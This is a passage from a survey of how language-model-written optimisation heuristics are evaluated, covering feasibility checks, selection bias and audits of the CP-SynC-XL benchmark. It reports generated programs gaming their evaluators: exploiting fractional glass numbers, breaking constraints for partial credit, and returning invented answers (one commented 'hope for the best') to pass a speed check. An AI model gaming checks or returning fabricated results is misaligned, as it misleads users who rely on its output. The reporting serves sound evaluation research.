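A separate ShinkaEvolve run that used exact checking throughout needed more samples and ended about 5 × 10⁻⁶ below the corrected solution. Lange and colleagues conclude that a search can work on a relaxed version of a problem and make the answer exact afterwards. This conclusion rests on two runs, which could differ by chance. The method also requires a correction that barely worsens the answer. Circles can always be shrunk slightly, but items packed into bins have fixed sizes, so repairing an overfull bin may require an extra bin.

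### Training a model on feasibility

A feasibility check can also shape the model that writes the programs. Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a fairly small open model, to write programs for a selection problem. Each item has a value, and many pairs of items are worth more or less together than separately. The program has to maximise the total value under four kinds of constraint:

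- The number of chosen items must lie between a lower and an upper limit.
- Some items require another item.
- Some pairs exclude each other.
- Each group may contribute at most one item.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For each instance, the model wrote 64 programs, and the training compared their rewards with one another. The reward was

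r = 0.1 × format + 0.2 × execution + 0.7 × quality.

If the solution broke no constraints, the quality term was the program's score, adjusted to a common scale; otherwise it was zero. A program whose solution broke a constraint could still get credit for correct format and working code.

After training, the model's programs returned feasible solutions for 97.8% of the test instances. On the remaining 2.2%, they exceeded the five-second limit, but none crashed or broke a constraint. Three standard methods, including the solver CP-SAT, each reached 98.3%. The untrained model reached 85.6% even when the researchers took the best of 64 programs for each instance.

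Massoudi and colleagues then repeated the training with one part changed at a time. The figures after the ± sign show how much the results varied across three training runs.

| Version | Feasible solutions (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 97.8 ± 0.2 |
| Partial credit for infeasible solutions | 57.4 |
| No rewards or penalties for the structure of the code | 74.8 ± 19.2 |
| Minimal prompt | 64.4 ± 7.8 |
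| Extra reward relative to a reference solution | 65.3 ± 11.5 |
| Extra pressure towards varied programs | 61.3 ± 9.8 |
| Different scaling of the quality score | 70.4 ± 24.4 |

With partial credit, each broken constraint reduced the quality score by a fixed amount instead of setting it to zero. As with the small penalties in bin packing, a heuristic can then score higher by breaking a constraint.

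The strict rule worked partly because feasible programs were already common. Early in training, about 23 of every 64 programs were feasible, and 86% of all groups contained at least one. On a problem like HeuriGym's wire planning, which no model solved, the quality term would be zero for every program, so the model would learn nothing from it. The method was also fragile. Changing only the scaling of the score reduced the feasible share to 70%, with very large differences between runs.

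A program that always obeys the constraints can still contain a serious error. Many programs from the untrained model used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. When a new solution scores lower than the current one, the method should accept it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the new score minus the current score and T is a setting that falls over time. Instead, 28.8% of the distinct programs of this type compared the new solution with the best one found so far.

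Suppose the best score so far is 100, the current score is 90, the new score is 89 and T is 5. The correct probability of accepting the new solution is e^(−1/5), or 82%. The faulty code uses e^(−11/5), or 11%, so it mostly stays where it is. Every solution it returns may be feasible, so a feasibility check cannot find the fault, which shows up only as a poor score. The trained model usually wrote this step correctly, and its feasible solutions were on average 5.0% below the best found by any method in the study, compared with 28.7% for the untrained model.

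Massoudi and colleagues also tested whether single programs could be reused, by taking one program from each of the three training runs and applying it unchanged to all the test instances. On average, these programs gave feasible solutions for 97.87% of the instances, so a program that passes on one instance can still fail on about one in fifty others of the same kind.

### When the checker is a simulator

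The constraints define a packing problem, so a correct checker can determine for certain whether a solution is allowed. Engineers usually want to know how a design will behave in the physical world, so they check it with a simulator, whose results are only as reliable as its assumptions. Simulations can also be slow, which makes it more useful to run quick tests first.

Lev (2026), in *Lens Optimisation Using the LLaMEA Framework Specifically for Optical Lens Design*, used LLaMEA to write programs that design a camera lens with six glass elements. A design consists of 18 continuous numbers, such as curvatures and thicknesses, and six choices from a catalogue of 120 glasses. The simulator traces rays of light through the lens and measures how far they spread on the sensor. The loss, which the program tries to minimise, is

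F = spread + 10 × P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅.

P₁ penalises rays that fail to reach the sensor. P₂ to P₅ concern the thickness of the glass at the edge and in the centre, the distance to the sensor, and the focal length, which determines the magnification. If no term in the loss can be negative, a low loss limits every violation. The best generated program reached a loss of 1.18 × 10⁻⁴, so none of P₂ to P₅ can be larger than that, and P₁ can be at most a tenth of it.

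A successful program took about 12 to 18 minutes to evaluate, so the gate first checked whether the code compiled, then ran it on a fast, made-up objective, and only then started the ray tracing. Across four experiments, 245 of 500 programs were valid. The trial run stopped 40 programs, 62 ran out of time, and four had syntax errors. Lev's published table includes no reason for the other 149 failures.

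The evaluator also corrected invalid designs instead of rejecting them. For example, it rounded a glass number of 37.6 to 38 and reduced a glass thickness of 25 to the limit of 20. Lev added this step after early programs exploited fractional glass numbers to get materials that do not exist. Correction ensures that every simulated design uses real glass and stays within its limits. But the evaluator must return the corrected design along with the score, or the program may report a lens that was never simulated.

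*LensDesigner* (2026) describes an agent that alters a lens directly rather than writing a program to do so. The first of its two checks is a paraxial calculation, which assumes that light travels close to the axis of the lens and at small angles to it, so that the sine of an angle is almost equal to the angle. The error in that assumption is 0.5% at 10° but 11% at 45°. The calculation is good enough to discard lenses whose focal length or aperture is far from the target, but it cannot predict how sharp the edges of a wide-angle picture will be. Designs that pass go on to full ray tracing in the commercial program Zemax, and the final results use only Zemax's figures.

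*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) applies the same order of checks to the energy supply of an office building in Naples. A coding agent chooses the equipment, including solar panels, batteries and heat pumps, and tries to minimise the cost over 25 years. Before each simulation, a validator tests whether all sizes are within their permitted ranges and whether the building has at least one source of heat. A design that fails is not simulated and does not count towards the agent's 50 attempts.

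The simulator then works through every hour of 2024, setting how the equipment runs. If the equipment cannot meet the demand, the simulator records the shortfall and adds €1,000 to the cost for each missing kilowatt-hour. The starting design's shortfall raised its cost to about €977 million, compared with €3.53 million for the best design. The agent can see these costs, but any design with a total shortfall above 0.001 kWh is infeasible, whatever its cost. The building needs about 1.65 million kWh a year, so this tolerance covers little more than rounding errors.

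The limit is strict, but the simulation used to check it is less exact. Buonanno and colleagues assume that the first year's running costs repeat for 25 years, with no growth in demand, no wear on the equipment and no change in energy prices. They also use the same electricity price at all hours, so a battery cannot save money by charging when power is cheap, and the search may return a smaller battery than the building should have. The simulator plans the whole year at once with the demand already known, which a real control system cannot do. A design that only just meets the cooling demand of 2024 passes the check but could fall short in the first hotter summer.

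## What a score on a few instances shows

An evaluator usually scores each heuristic on a small sample of instances, such as 20 lists of items, but the user wants to know how it will perform on future lists. The average on the sample only estimates this, and the error depends on which lists are in the sample. A search then keeps the heuristic with the highest average out of hundreds or thousands, and that heuristic's score is probably due partly to luck. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

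### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose that N programs are equally good and the evaluator tests each on K instances. A program's score on one instance varies around its true average with a standard deviation of s points. Its average over K instances varies less, with a standard deviation of s/√K. The winner's average then exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

(s/√K) × √(2 ln N).

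The second factor comes from a short argument. Let M be the largest of N random numbers Z₁, …, Z_N, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tZ₁)] + … + E[e^(tZ_N)] = N·e^(t²/2),

where E means the expected value. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

This limit is somewhat higher than the expected value. With s = 5 points, K = 20 and N = 1,000, the limit is 4.2 points, but the expected inflation is about 3.6 points. With only five instances, the expected inflation rises to about 7.2 points. All the programs in this example are equally good, so the winner's apparent lead is entirely due to chance.

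| Number of programs | Expected value of M | Limit, √(2 ln N) | Expected inflation, 5 instances | Expected inflation, 20 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 10.9 points | 5.4 points |

Going from a thousand programs to a million raises the inflation by half. Using four times as many instances halves it.

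The figures for expected inflation assume that the instances are independent, the noise is normally distributed, and the programs' errors are independent of one another. The last assumption rarely holds, because all the programs run on the same instances and many are variants of one another. For example, an easy list of instances raises every score together without changing the ranking. If the programs share three quarters of the variance in their errors, the winner's expected lead from luck halves, from 3.6 points to 1.8. Noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution can increase the inflation, especially when K is small.

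Real programs also differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true quality of 1,000 programs varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each average over 20 instances has a standard error of 1.12 points. The winner should then score about 4.9 points above average, with about 2.2 points from its true quality and 2.7 from luck. The true quality of the best program should be about 3.2 points above average, so the search tends to pick a worse one.

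### Inflation in experiments

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by letting language models rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were to sort questions, sort bank customers' queries and solve school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 other questions.

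With 16 questions in the fixed set, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts a fourfold reduction for 16 times as many questions because the error falls with the square root of their number. Hu and Tang did not test optimisation code, where the scores may be less noisy.

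The inflation can build up when a loop reuses the same questions. On the first accepted rewrite, a fuller version of the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed average was 9.1. After 11 to 20 rounds, the inflation reached 13.6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and took a tenth as much testing as the loop itself. A single estimate was still typically off by nearly 6 points.

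Search over programs can suffer in the same way. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested several methods for writing programs that call a language model repeatedly to solve competition maths problems. The methods chose programs by their accuracy on the 2024 competition, using about 100 answers per program. On the 2025 competition, the chosen programs' accuracy dropped by more than 10%. A simple majority vote designed by hand lost only about 5%, so harder problems in 2025 may explain only part of the drop. The chosen programs were also less accurate than first reported when the researchers ran them ten times on the original 2024 problems, which a change in difficulty cannot explain.

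Gideoni and colleagues recommend retesting only the leading programs. Giving just the top 20% a longer test takes about half as much testing as giving it to every program. They found retesting unnecessary for ten heuristic-design tasks from programming contests, because the scores varied little between evaluations. But repeating a run on the same instances reduces only the effect of the program's own random choices. A heuristic that makes no random choices gets the same score every time and can still rank high because the chosen instances happened to suit it.

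A similar problem arose at Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They had AlphaEvolve rewrite the code of a standard probe, and it generated and scored about 2,500 versions. The best score improved sharply early on, but the researchers attribute this largely to "climbing randomness". Training starts from random values, and some of these happen to suit the scoring formula.

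The final probe still did better than the original, with a weighted error of 2.53% on test data compared with 3.53%, but Kramár and colleagues say the improvement was smaller than the search had suggested. Luck probably explains only part of the gap, because the test data deliberately included kinds of prompt, such as very long ones, that the search had not used. To reduce the noise, the researchers changed the evaluator to train each candidate from several random starting points. They also recommend tracking measurements that the search does not optimise, and starting with small runs to find faults in the evaluator.

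Keeping the best of many runs that differ only in their random starting point can improve results on new data. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. This reduced the loss on test data by 0.008 on average compared with the median starting point. Choosing a better type of probe reduced the loss much more, from 0.064 for a simple linear probe to 0.025 for the best type.

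### Training, validation and test instances

To guard against overfitting, developers usually divide the instances into three sets. The search can score programs on the training set any number of times. The developer uses the validation set to choose among a few finished programs, and the test set only to measure the one chosen. Separate sets also reveal programs that hard-code answers to the training instances.

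Romera-Paredes and colleagues followed this design for both of FunSearch's bin-packing experiments. In one, item sizes were spread evenly from 20 to 100. In the other, they followed a Weibull distribution, with most near 40.

| Set | Even sizes | Weibull sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 lists of 120 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
| Validation | 20 lists of 250 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
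| Test | 80 public lists of 120 to 1,000 items | 11 lists of 5,000 to 100,000 items |

The longer test lists guard against heuristics that work at only one length, as does the ban on functions that use the number of bins. Five lists is a small sample, but each has thousands of items, so its score should vary much less than a short list's. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also repeated the whole Weibull search ten times. On lists of 10,000 items, the resulting heuristics used an average of 0.44% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 3.90% for best fit. All ten beat best fit, so a single lucky search cannot explain the result.

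In their vehicle-routing study, Wang, Liu and colleagues retested the twelve shortlisted programs on a validation set of 90 new instances of the same kind, using three random seeds instead of one. All twelve scored lower, by 0.09 to 0.19 percentage points. Some of this drop may be because the new instances were harder.

The order changed considerably on validation. Program 153, which scored best in the search, came sixth. Program 135 rose from eighth to first, so the researchers selected it for the final tests. They also tested programs 143 and 147, which came second and third on validation, but only after seeing how program 135 did on new kinds of instance.

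The table gives the final results as the average percentage reduction from the starting distance. The first row covers 270 new instances of the kind used in the search, and each other row covers 90 instances with different layouts, demands and vehicle capacities. LKH and HGS are the solvers that improved the chosen groups of routes, and the search used only LKH. The hand-written rule and the two neural networks come from earlier work.

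| Test | Program 135 | Program 143 | Program 147 | Hand-written rule | Neural network A | Neural network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind, 500 customers, LKH | 5.20 | 5.26 | 5.23 | 5.27 | 5.35 | 5.37 |
| New kinds, 500, LKH | 7.51 | 7.64 | 7.62 | 7.55 | 7.27 | 7.00 |
| New kinds, 1,000, LKH | 4.10 | 4.25 | 4.24 | 4.06 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| New kinds, 2,000, LKH | 2.71 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 2.22 | 2.09 |
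| New kinds, 500, HGS | 7.84 | 7.94 | 7.88 | 7.91 | 7.88 | 7.80 |
| New kinds, 1,000, HGS | 4.53 | 4.66 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.35 |
| New kinds, 2,000, HGS | 3.16 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 3.14 | 3.08 | 2.91 |

Program 135 did worse than programs 143 and 147 in all seven tests, including the one that used the same kind of instance as the validation set. Its validation score was only 0.040 points higher than program 143's. The published intervals for the 270 test instances imply a standard error of about 0.016 points for the difference between program 135 and the hand-written rule. If the difference between two generated programs varies about as much from instance to instance, its standard error on 90 instances is nearly 0.03 points, so a lead of 0.040 could easily be luck.

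Wang, Liu and colleagues kept program 135 as their main result. Switching to program 143 because of its test scores would have turned the test set into another validation set and biased the reported score upwards. They suggest that future studies validate programs on several kinds and sizes of instance before choosing one.

Program 135 had mixed results against the three older methods, two neural networks and a hand-written rule. On the kind of instance used in the search, it was 0.07 to 0.17 points behind all three. On the new kinds with LKH, it beat both neural networks by 0.24 to 0.62 points. Its differences from the hand-written rule on the new kinds were too small to separate from chance. The best score had risen from 4.74% to 5.36% during the search, but that rise did not indicate whether the program would beat a good existing rule.

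### Bin-packing heuristics on other lists

A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot show how a heuristic performs elsewhere. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five published heuristics written by language models against five rules designed by people, on 6,064 instances from 12 collections. Three of the heuristics came from FunSearch and two from the work on Evolution of Heuristics.

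Best fit had the lowest average excess, using 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. One of FunSearch's heuristics for evenly spread item sizes, which Sim and colleagues call FS1, came second. FSW, the FunSearch heuristic for Weibull sizes, came last, using 113% more bins than the lower bound. But on new Weibull lists of 5,000 items, FSW used only 0.69% more, compared with 4.14% for best fit.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, explain why such heuristics depend on the sizes of the items. The heuristic FS1 puts an item into a bin if that would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise, it chooses the first bin that would still have more than 21 units free, opening a new one if necessary. Items are at least 20 units in size, so FS1 avoids most gaps that would be too small for another item.

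The same rule wastes space when the items are smaller. Suppose 180 items of size 10 arrive and each bin holds 150. Best fit puts 15 items into each bin and uses 12 bins. FS1 opens a new bin after every 12 items, because a thirteenth would leave 20 units free, so it uses 15 bins, 25% more. In bins that hold thousands of units, a gap of 21 hardly matters and FS1 behaves much like first fit, which puts each item into the first bin with enough room. This probably helps explain FS1's good rank in the benchmark, where many bins are that large.

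The number of items matters too. Herrmann and Pallez found that, on lists with evenly spread sizes, FS1 was worse than best fit on average when there were fewer than 90 items. Like the gap rule, FS1 keeps room for later items, and a short list may end before they arrive.

Herrmann and Pallez replaced the numbers 7 and 21 with two adjustable limits. With the limits set to 5 and 24, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on evenly spread sizes. When the limits were chosen to suit each distribution, which took minutes on a laptop, versions of the rule beat every generated heuristic they tested. The adjusted rules are still specialised, because with fixed limits they can also do badly on other sizes or short lists.

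Adjusting the numbers in a heuristic can go wrong. Sim and colleagues used irace, a standard tuning program, to adjust FS1's numbers on five lists with evenly spread sizes. The table shows the percentage of extra bins on public lists with the same distribution.

| Items per list | Best fit | FS1 | FS1 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81 | 5.30 | 5.71 |
| 250 | 6.06 | 4.19 | 6.06 |
| 500 | 5.37 | 3.11 | 5.54 |
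| 1,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 | 5.16 |

Tuning removed most or all of FS1's advantage. This may be because 5,000 evaluations on only five lists favoured numbers that suited those lists by chance, or because the tuning program failed to find numbers as good as the originals.

### Overfitting and deliberate specialisation

A heuristic overfits if it does well on the training instances but worse on new instances of the same kind. A specialised heuristic does well on new instances of one kind but may do badly on other kinds. FSW is specialised by this definition, because it beat best fit on new Weibull lists. Herrmann and Pallez cite the benchmark by Sim and colleagues as evidence that many evolved heuristics overfit, but most of the benchmark's collections test heuristics on lists of a different kind from the training lists.

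Sim and colleagues also made new lists of items with sizes from 20 to 100, ordering the items so that a particular heuristic would win. FS2, another FunSearch heuristic for evenly spread sizes, had come eighth in the main benchmark. On the new lists won by other heuristics, it came within 1% of the winner 28% of the time, more often than any other method. Best fit did so 12% of the time. FS2 therefore performed well on unfamiliar orders as long as the item sizes stayed in the range it was made for.

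Specialisation is legitimate when the developer declares it. Google's scheduling rule for Borg only has to suit the jobs in Google's data centres. For FS1, a useful declaration would give the bin size, the range and distribution of item sizes, and the minimum number of items. A program could then switch to best fit as soon as an item smaller than 20 arrived. If the workload changes over time, the developer also has to repeat the test on recent instances.

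Some newer systems are designed to produce specialised heuristics. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* (2026) lists several that group instances by their features, or by which heuristics do well on them, and develop heuristics for the different groups. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a method for finding the kinds of instance on which each of two heuristics is better. A language model writes code that generates and alters instances, and the system keeps the instances that most favour one heuristic over the other. If one heuristic does better even on instances designed to favour the other, the system classes the other as dominated. Otherwise, it trains a decision tree, a series of simple questions about an instance's features, to identify when each heuristic does better.

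## What audits find in programs that passed

The records of an evaluation gate cannot include the faults it missed. Finding those requires reading the code of programs that have already passed, or testing them more thoroughly. Such audits give an idea of the rate of false acceptance, or how often a gate lets a wrong program through.

The gate in CP-SynC-XL, the benchmark of 100 combinatorial problems described earlier, checked that a program ran, returned output in the right format and finished a harder instance within 30 seconds. It did not check whether the answers were correct. Wang, Song and colleagues tested correctness afterwards, so their results provide a large-scale audit of what this kind of gate lets through.

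### Wrong answers in CP-SynC-XL

Of the 100 problems, 58 require only a solution that satisfies the constraints, and the other 42 require the best such solution. The problems include scheduling bus drivers, choosing sites for warehouses and solving picture puzzles. The researchers collected or generated 4,577 instances, with a median of 60 per problem. Their main results cover the 2,565 instances that a reference solver could handle in 256 seconds.

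GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote programs in three ways:

- In plain Python, the model wrote the whole search procedure.
- In Python with OR-Tools, the model described the variables, constraints and objective, and the CP-SAT solver did the searching.
- In MiniZinc, a language designed for describing such problems, the model again wrote only the description, and CP-SAT did the searching.

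In a basic prompt, the researchers asked only for a correct program. In an efficiency prompt, they also suggested techniques such as tighter bounds and pruning (skipping parts of the search that cannot contain a good solution). They inserted every solution returned within 256 seconds into a trusted model of the problem to check whether it satisfied the constraints and, for the 42 optimisation problems, whether it was optimal.

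Fidelity is the share of returned solutions that passed this independent check.

| Model | Written in | Prompt | Solution returned (% of instances) | Correct (% of instances) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | Basic | 47.8 | 29.1 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | Efficiency | 56.8 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python with OR-Tools | Basic | 52.3 | 43.9 | 83.9 |
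| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 53.8 | 36.5 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | Basic | 33.8 | 30.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | Efficiency | 32.3 | 26.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | Basic | 78.1 | 63.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | Efficiency | 78.1 | 63.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python with OR-Tools | Basic | 78.6 | 70.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 80.2 | 71.1 | 88.7 |
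| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | Basic | 56.5 | 52.2 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | Efficiency | 59.7 | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | Basic | 70.8 | 60.6 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | Efficiency | 76.1 | 64.0 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python with OR-Tools | Basic | 81.6 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 81.4 | 72.2 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | Basic | 58.8 | 54.4 | 92.5 |
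| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | Efficiency | 57.0 | 50.8 | 89.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest fidelity, 51.9%, when writing plain Python with the efficiency prompt. Out of every 100 instances, these programs returned right answers on about 30 and wrong answers on about 27, and gave no usable answer on the other 43.

With MiniZinc, every model returned fewer answers overall and fewer wrong ones. MiniZinc's language checks stop some faulty descriptions before the solver starts. The solver also guarantees that an answer obeys the constraints in the description it received, whereas a plain Python program can return anything in the right format.

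Some of the published figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 disagree. The table implies that its basic-prompt programs gave wrong answers on 18.7% of the instances in plain Python and 8.4% with OR-Tools, but an appendix lists 739 and 469 wrong answers, or 28.8% and 18.3%. The appendix's counts for the other two models match the table, so those results are more reliable. The MiniZinc comparison is also in some doubt. One of the MiniZinc repair prompts refers to feedback from an evaluation script, so those programs may have had help that the others did not.

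### Feasible answers that counted as wrong

Most heuristics are not required to give optimal answers, but that requirement explains only a few of the wrong answers here. GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs gave 377 wrong answers with the basic prompt, and only 55 of them were feasible but suboptimal. A feasibility check that caught the other 322 would have raised fidelity from 81.2% to about 97%.

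Wang, Song and colleagues limit their claims to programs written in one request and revised at most four times. They exclude evolutionary systems such as FunSearch, so the fidelity figures do not estimate how often FunSearch accepts a wrong program. The figures also cover some programs that never passed the 30-second check.

### Misread problem descriptions

The programs written with OR-Tools and the basic prompt returned 837 answers that broke a constraint of the trusted model. Wang, Song and colleagues traced the cause of about 750 of these, on twelve problems, and found that the language model had mistranslated the problem description in every case. They sort the mistakes into four kinds.

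| Mistake | Share of traced answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a constraint | 38% | The description lists nine rules and the program includes seven |
| Guessing how to write the output | 36% | The program marks an unmatched kidney donor in a way that the checker does not accept |
| Assuming a more familiar problem | 16% | The program makes a buyer visit every city, although the buyer may skip some |
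| Misreading a special value | 10% | A fuel cost of 0 means a free move, but the program treats it as a missing road |

An omitted constraint produces no error message. Suppose a bin-packing description says that two chemicals must never share a bin, but the program omits this rule. The solver then finds an optimal packing for the problem without the rule and reports success. A feasibility check can detect the mistake only if it includes the rule. In Karapetyan's system, the model writes both the heuristic and the check, so it could omit the rule from both.

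The output mistakes are partly due to the benchmark itself. In the kidney exchange problem, patients with incompatible donors swap donors. The description did not make clear how to record a pair outside any exchange. All three models recorded such a pair as its own successor, which is reasonable, but the reference checker does not allow it, so some of these rejections may be false. The effect on the totals is small. For GPT-5.3-Codex with OR-Tools and the basic prompt, the four problems with this kind of mistake account for 51 wrong answers, and accepting all of them would raise fidelity from 89.3% to about 92%.

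All three models failed several problems in the same way. For instance, in the problem where the buyer may skip cities, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required the buyer to visit every city, as in the travelling salesman problem. Comparing different models' answers would not reliably expose such a mistake, because the models can solve the same wrong problem.

### Invented answers in plain Python

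Plain Python programs had all four kinds of mistake, as well as bugs in the search. Wang, Song and colleagues estimate that the search bugs caused 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers with the basic prompt, 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These shares are approximate because they assumed that the model had misread any problem it also got wrong with OR-Tools.

Many of the programs returned a made-up answer when the search became too hard. In one problem, small squares must be arranged to fill a large one exactly. GPT-5.3-Codex's program did not attempt this if there were more than 34 small squares or the large square was more than 90 units wide, and instead returned a list that put every small square in the same corner. In another problem, the program must find a closed route of knight's moves on a chessboard. DeepSeek-V3.2's program made 20 random attempts and then, with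 the comment "hope for the best", listed the squares row by row.

A program that kept searching past 30 seconds failed the speed check, while one that gave up and returned a list of the right length passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs more often returned nothing when they gave up, which partly explains the model's higher fidelity in plain Python.

### Faults introduced by asking for speed

The efficiency prompt rarely made programs much faster. In plain Python and with OR-Tools, the median speed hardly changed, and the new version was slower on 40% to 63% of the instances that both versions solved. The prompt changed the results of the two stronger models by at most 3.6 percentage points in either direction. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and OR-Tools, the share of correct answers fell by 7.4 points and fidelity by 16.1.

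Wang, Song and colleagues wrote a script to look for six patterns behind the worst declines. The table shows how common each pattern was among the efficiency-prompt programs of its type, and compares the average share of correct answers in those programs with that in their basic-prompt versions.

| Pattern | Written in | Share of programs | GPT-5.3-Codex (points) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (points) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (points) |
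|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bound without a proof | Python with OR-Tools | 13.5% | +2.8 | +2.2 | −6.7 |
| An equivalent description that slows the solver | Python with OR-Tools | 4.0% | +15.0 | −7.8 | +2.9 |
| A starting solution from the model's own code | Python with OR-Tools | 19.5% | +0.9 | +1.8 | +6.1 |
| A complete search replaced by an incomplete one | Plain Python | 16.2% | +1.8 | +5.5 | −3.7 |
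| An objective replaced by an assumed optimum | MiniZinc | 0.7% | −33.4 | – | – |
| Large amounts of redundant description | MiniZinc | 29.1% | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

Most of the averages are positive, so the patterns are risks rather than faults in themselves. The script also cannot establish causes. For example, it flags a program for an unproved bound if a comment in the code mentions a tight bound.

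**Bounds without a proof.** A bound tells the solver to ignore values above or below some limit. A correct bound saves time, while a wrong one can remove the best solution. In one problem, a printer has to arrange designs on templates and decide how many times to press each template, using as few pressings as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex's basic program asked the solver to minimise the number of pressings. Its efficiency version tried one total after another and limited the copies of each design from any one template, roughly like this:

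```
spare = slots_per_template * pressings - total_demand
largest_number_of_copies = demand_for_this_design + spare
```

The share of correct answers fell from 100% to 43%. Wang, Song and colleagues blame the limit, which they say fails when one design has to absorb most of the spare copies. But the limit is correct if every design must meet its demand. For example, ten pressings of a template with four slots give 40 copies. If total demand is 36, there are 4 spare copies, so a design with a demand of 9 cannot get more than 13 without leaving another design short. If the problem does not allow a shortfall, the decline has another cause, possibly repeated searches that ran out of time. In either case, the limit was unverified code, because the model supplied no proof.

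A clearer error occurred in a problem about covering bus routes with as few driver shifts as possible. The input included a lower bound on the number of shifts, and GPT-5.3-Codex's program fixed the number at this bound instead of minimising it. The share of correct answers fell from 75% to 8.3%. A lower bound can be below the true minimum. For example, three items of size 6 have a total size of 18, so they need at least two bins of size 10. But no two of the items fit in one bin, so the true minimum is three, and a program that must use exactly two bins finds no packing. The average drop of 33.4 points in the table covers only two programs, and this one accounts for almost all of it.

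**Loss of completeness.** A complete search is certain to find a solution if one exists and there is enough time. An incomplete search may miss it. An anti-magic square is a grid of the numbers from 1 to n² in which the sums of the rows, columns and two diagonals are all different and form an unbroken sequence. GPT-5.3-Codex's basic program tried every arrangement for small squares and otherwise swapped numbers at random:

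```
if the square is small:
    try every arrangement
otherwise:
    swap two numbers chosen at random, and repeat
```

The efficiency version dropped the exhaustive search. It also chose 85% of its swaps from lines whose sums were duplicated or too extreme. This improves a bad arrangement quickly, but the search can then get stuck in one that is nearly right. The share of correct answers fell from 82.6% to 8.7%. The biased swaps probably caused most of this drop, because the exhaustive search had only covered small squares. The new program ran normally, and its output gave no sign that the exhaustive search was missing.

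The other patterns had mixed effects. For a knight's tour of a chessboard, GPT-5.3-Codex used an old rule of thumb to find a route and forced CP-SAT to follow it, which raised the share of correct answers from 6.7% to 56.7%. The same method removes correct solutions if the route is wrong. Passing the route as a hint would be safer, because the solver can ignore a hint. On a puzzle about connecting pairs of numbers, GPT-5.3-Codex expanded a 40-line MiniZinc description to 156 lines by adding constraints meant to help the solver. On four of the six instances, the expanded description was too large to load within 256 seconds, and the share of correct answers fell from 100% to zero.

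### What repair fixed

For each program, Wang, Song and colleagues compared the first version that passed the small test with the final version. The next table covers about 4,500 instances, apparently including many that the main results leave out as too hard, so its percentages are lower.

| Programs | Correct, first working version (%) | Correct, final version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python, basic prompt | 40.3 | 41.8 |
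| Plain Python, efficiency prompt | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Python with OR-Tools, basic prompt | 43.5 | 47.1 |
| Python with OR-Tools, efficiency prompt | 45.4 | 46.8 |

Almost all of the improvement from repair came from instances where the first version had crashed or returned the wrong format. In plain Python with the efficiency prompt, repair gained 89 correct answers and lost 99. A program with a missing constraint already runs and returns the right format, so the gate had no error to send back. The model usually kept the risky shortcuts from its first version and sometimes added more.

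Repair can fix wrong answers if the automatic checks detect them, as they did in the 3D packing experiment, where the feedback to the model listed the broken constraints.

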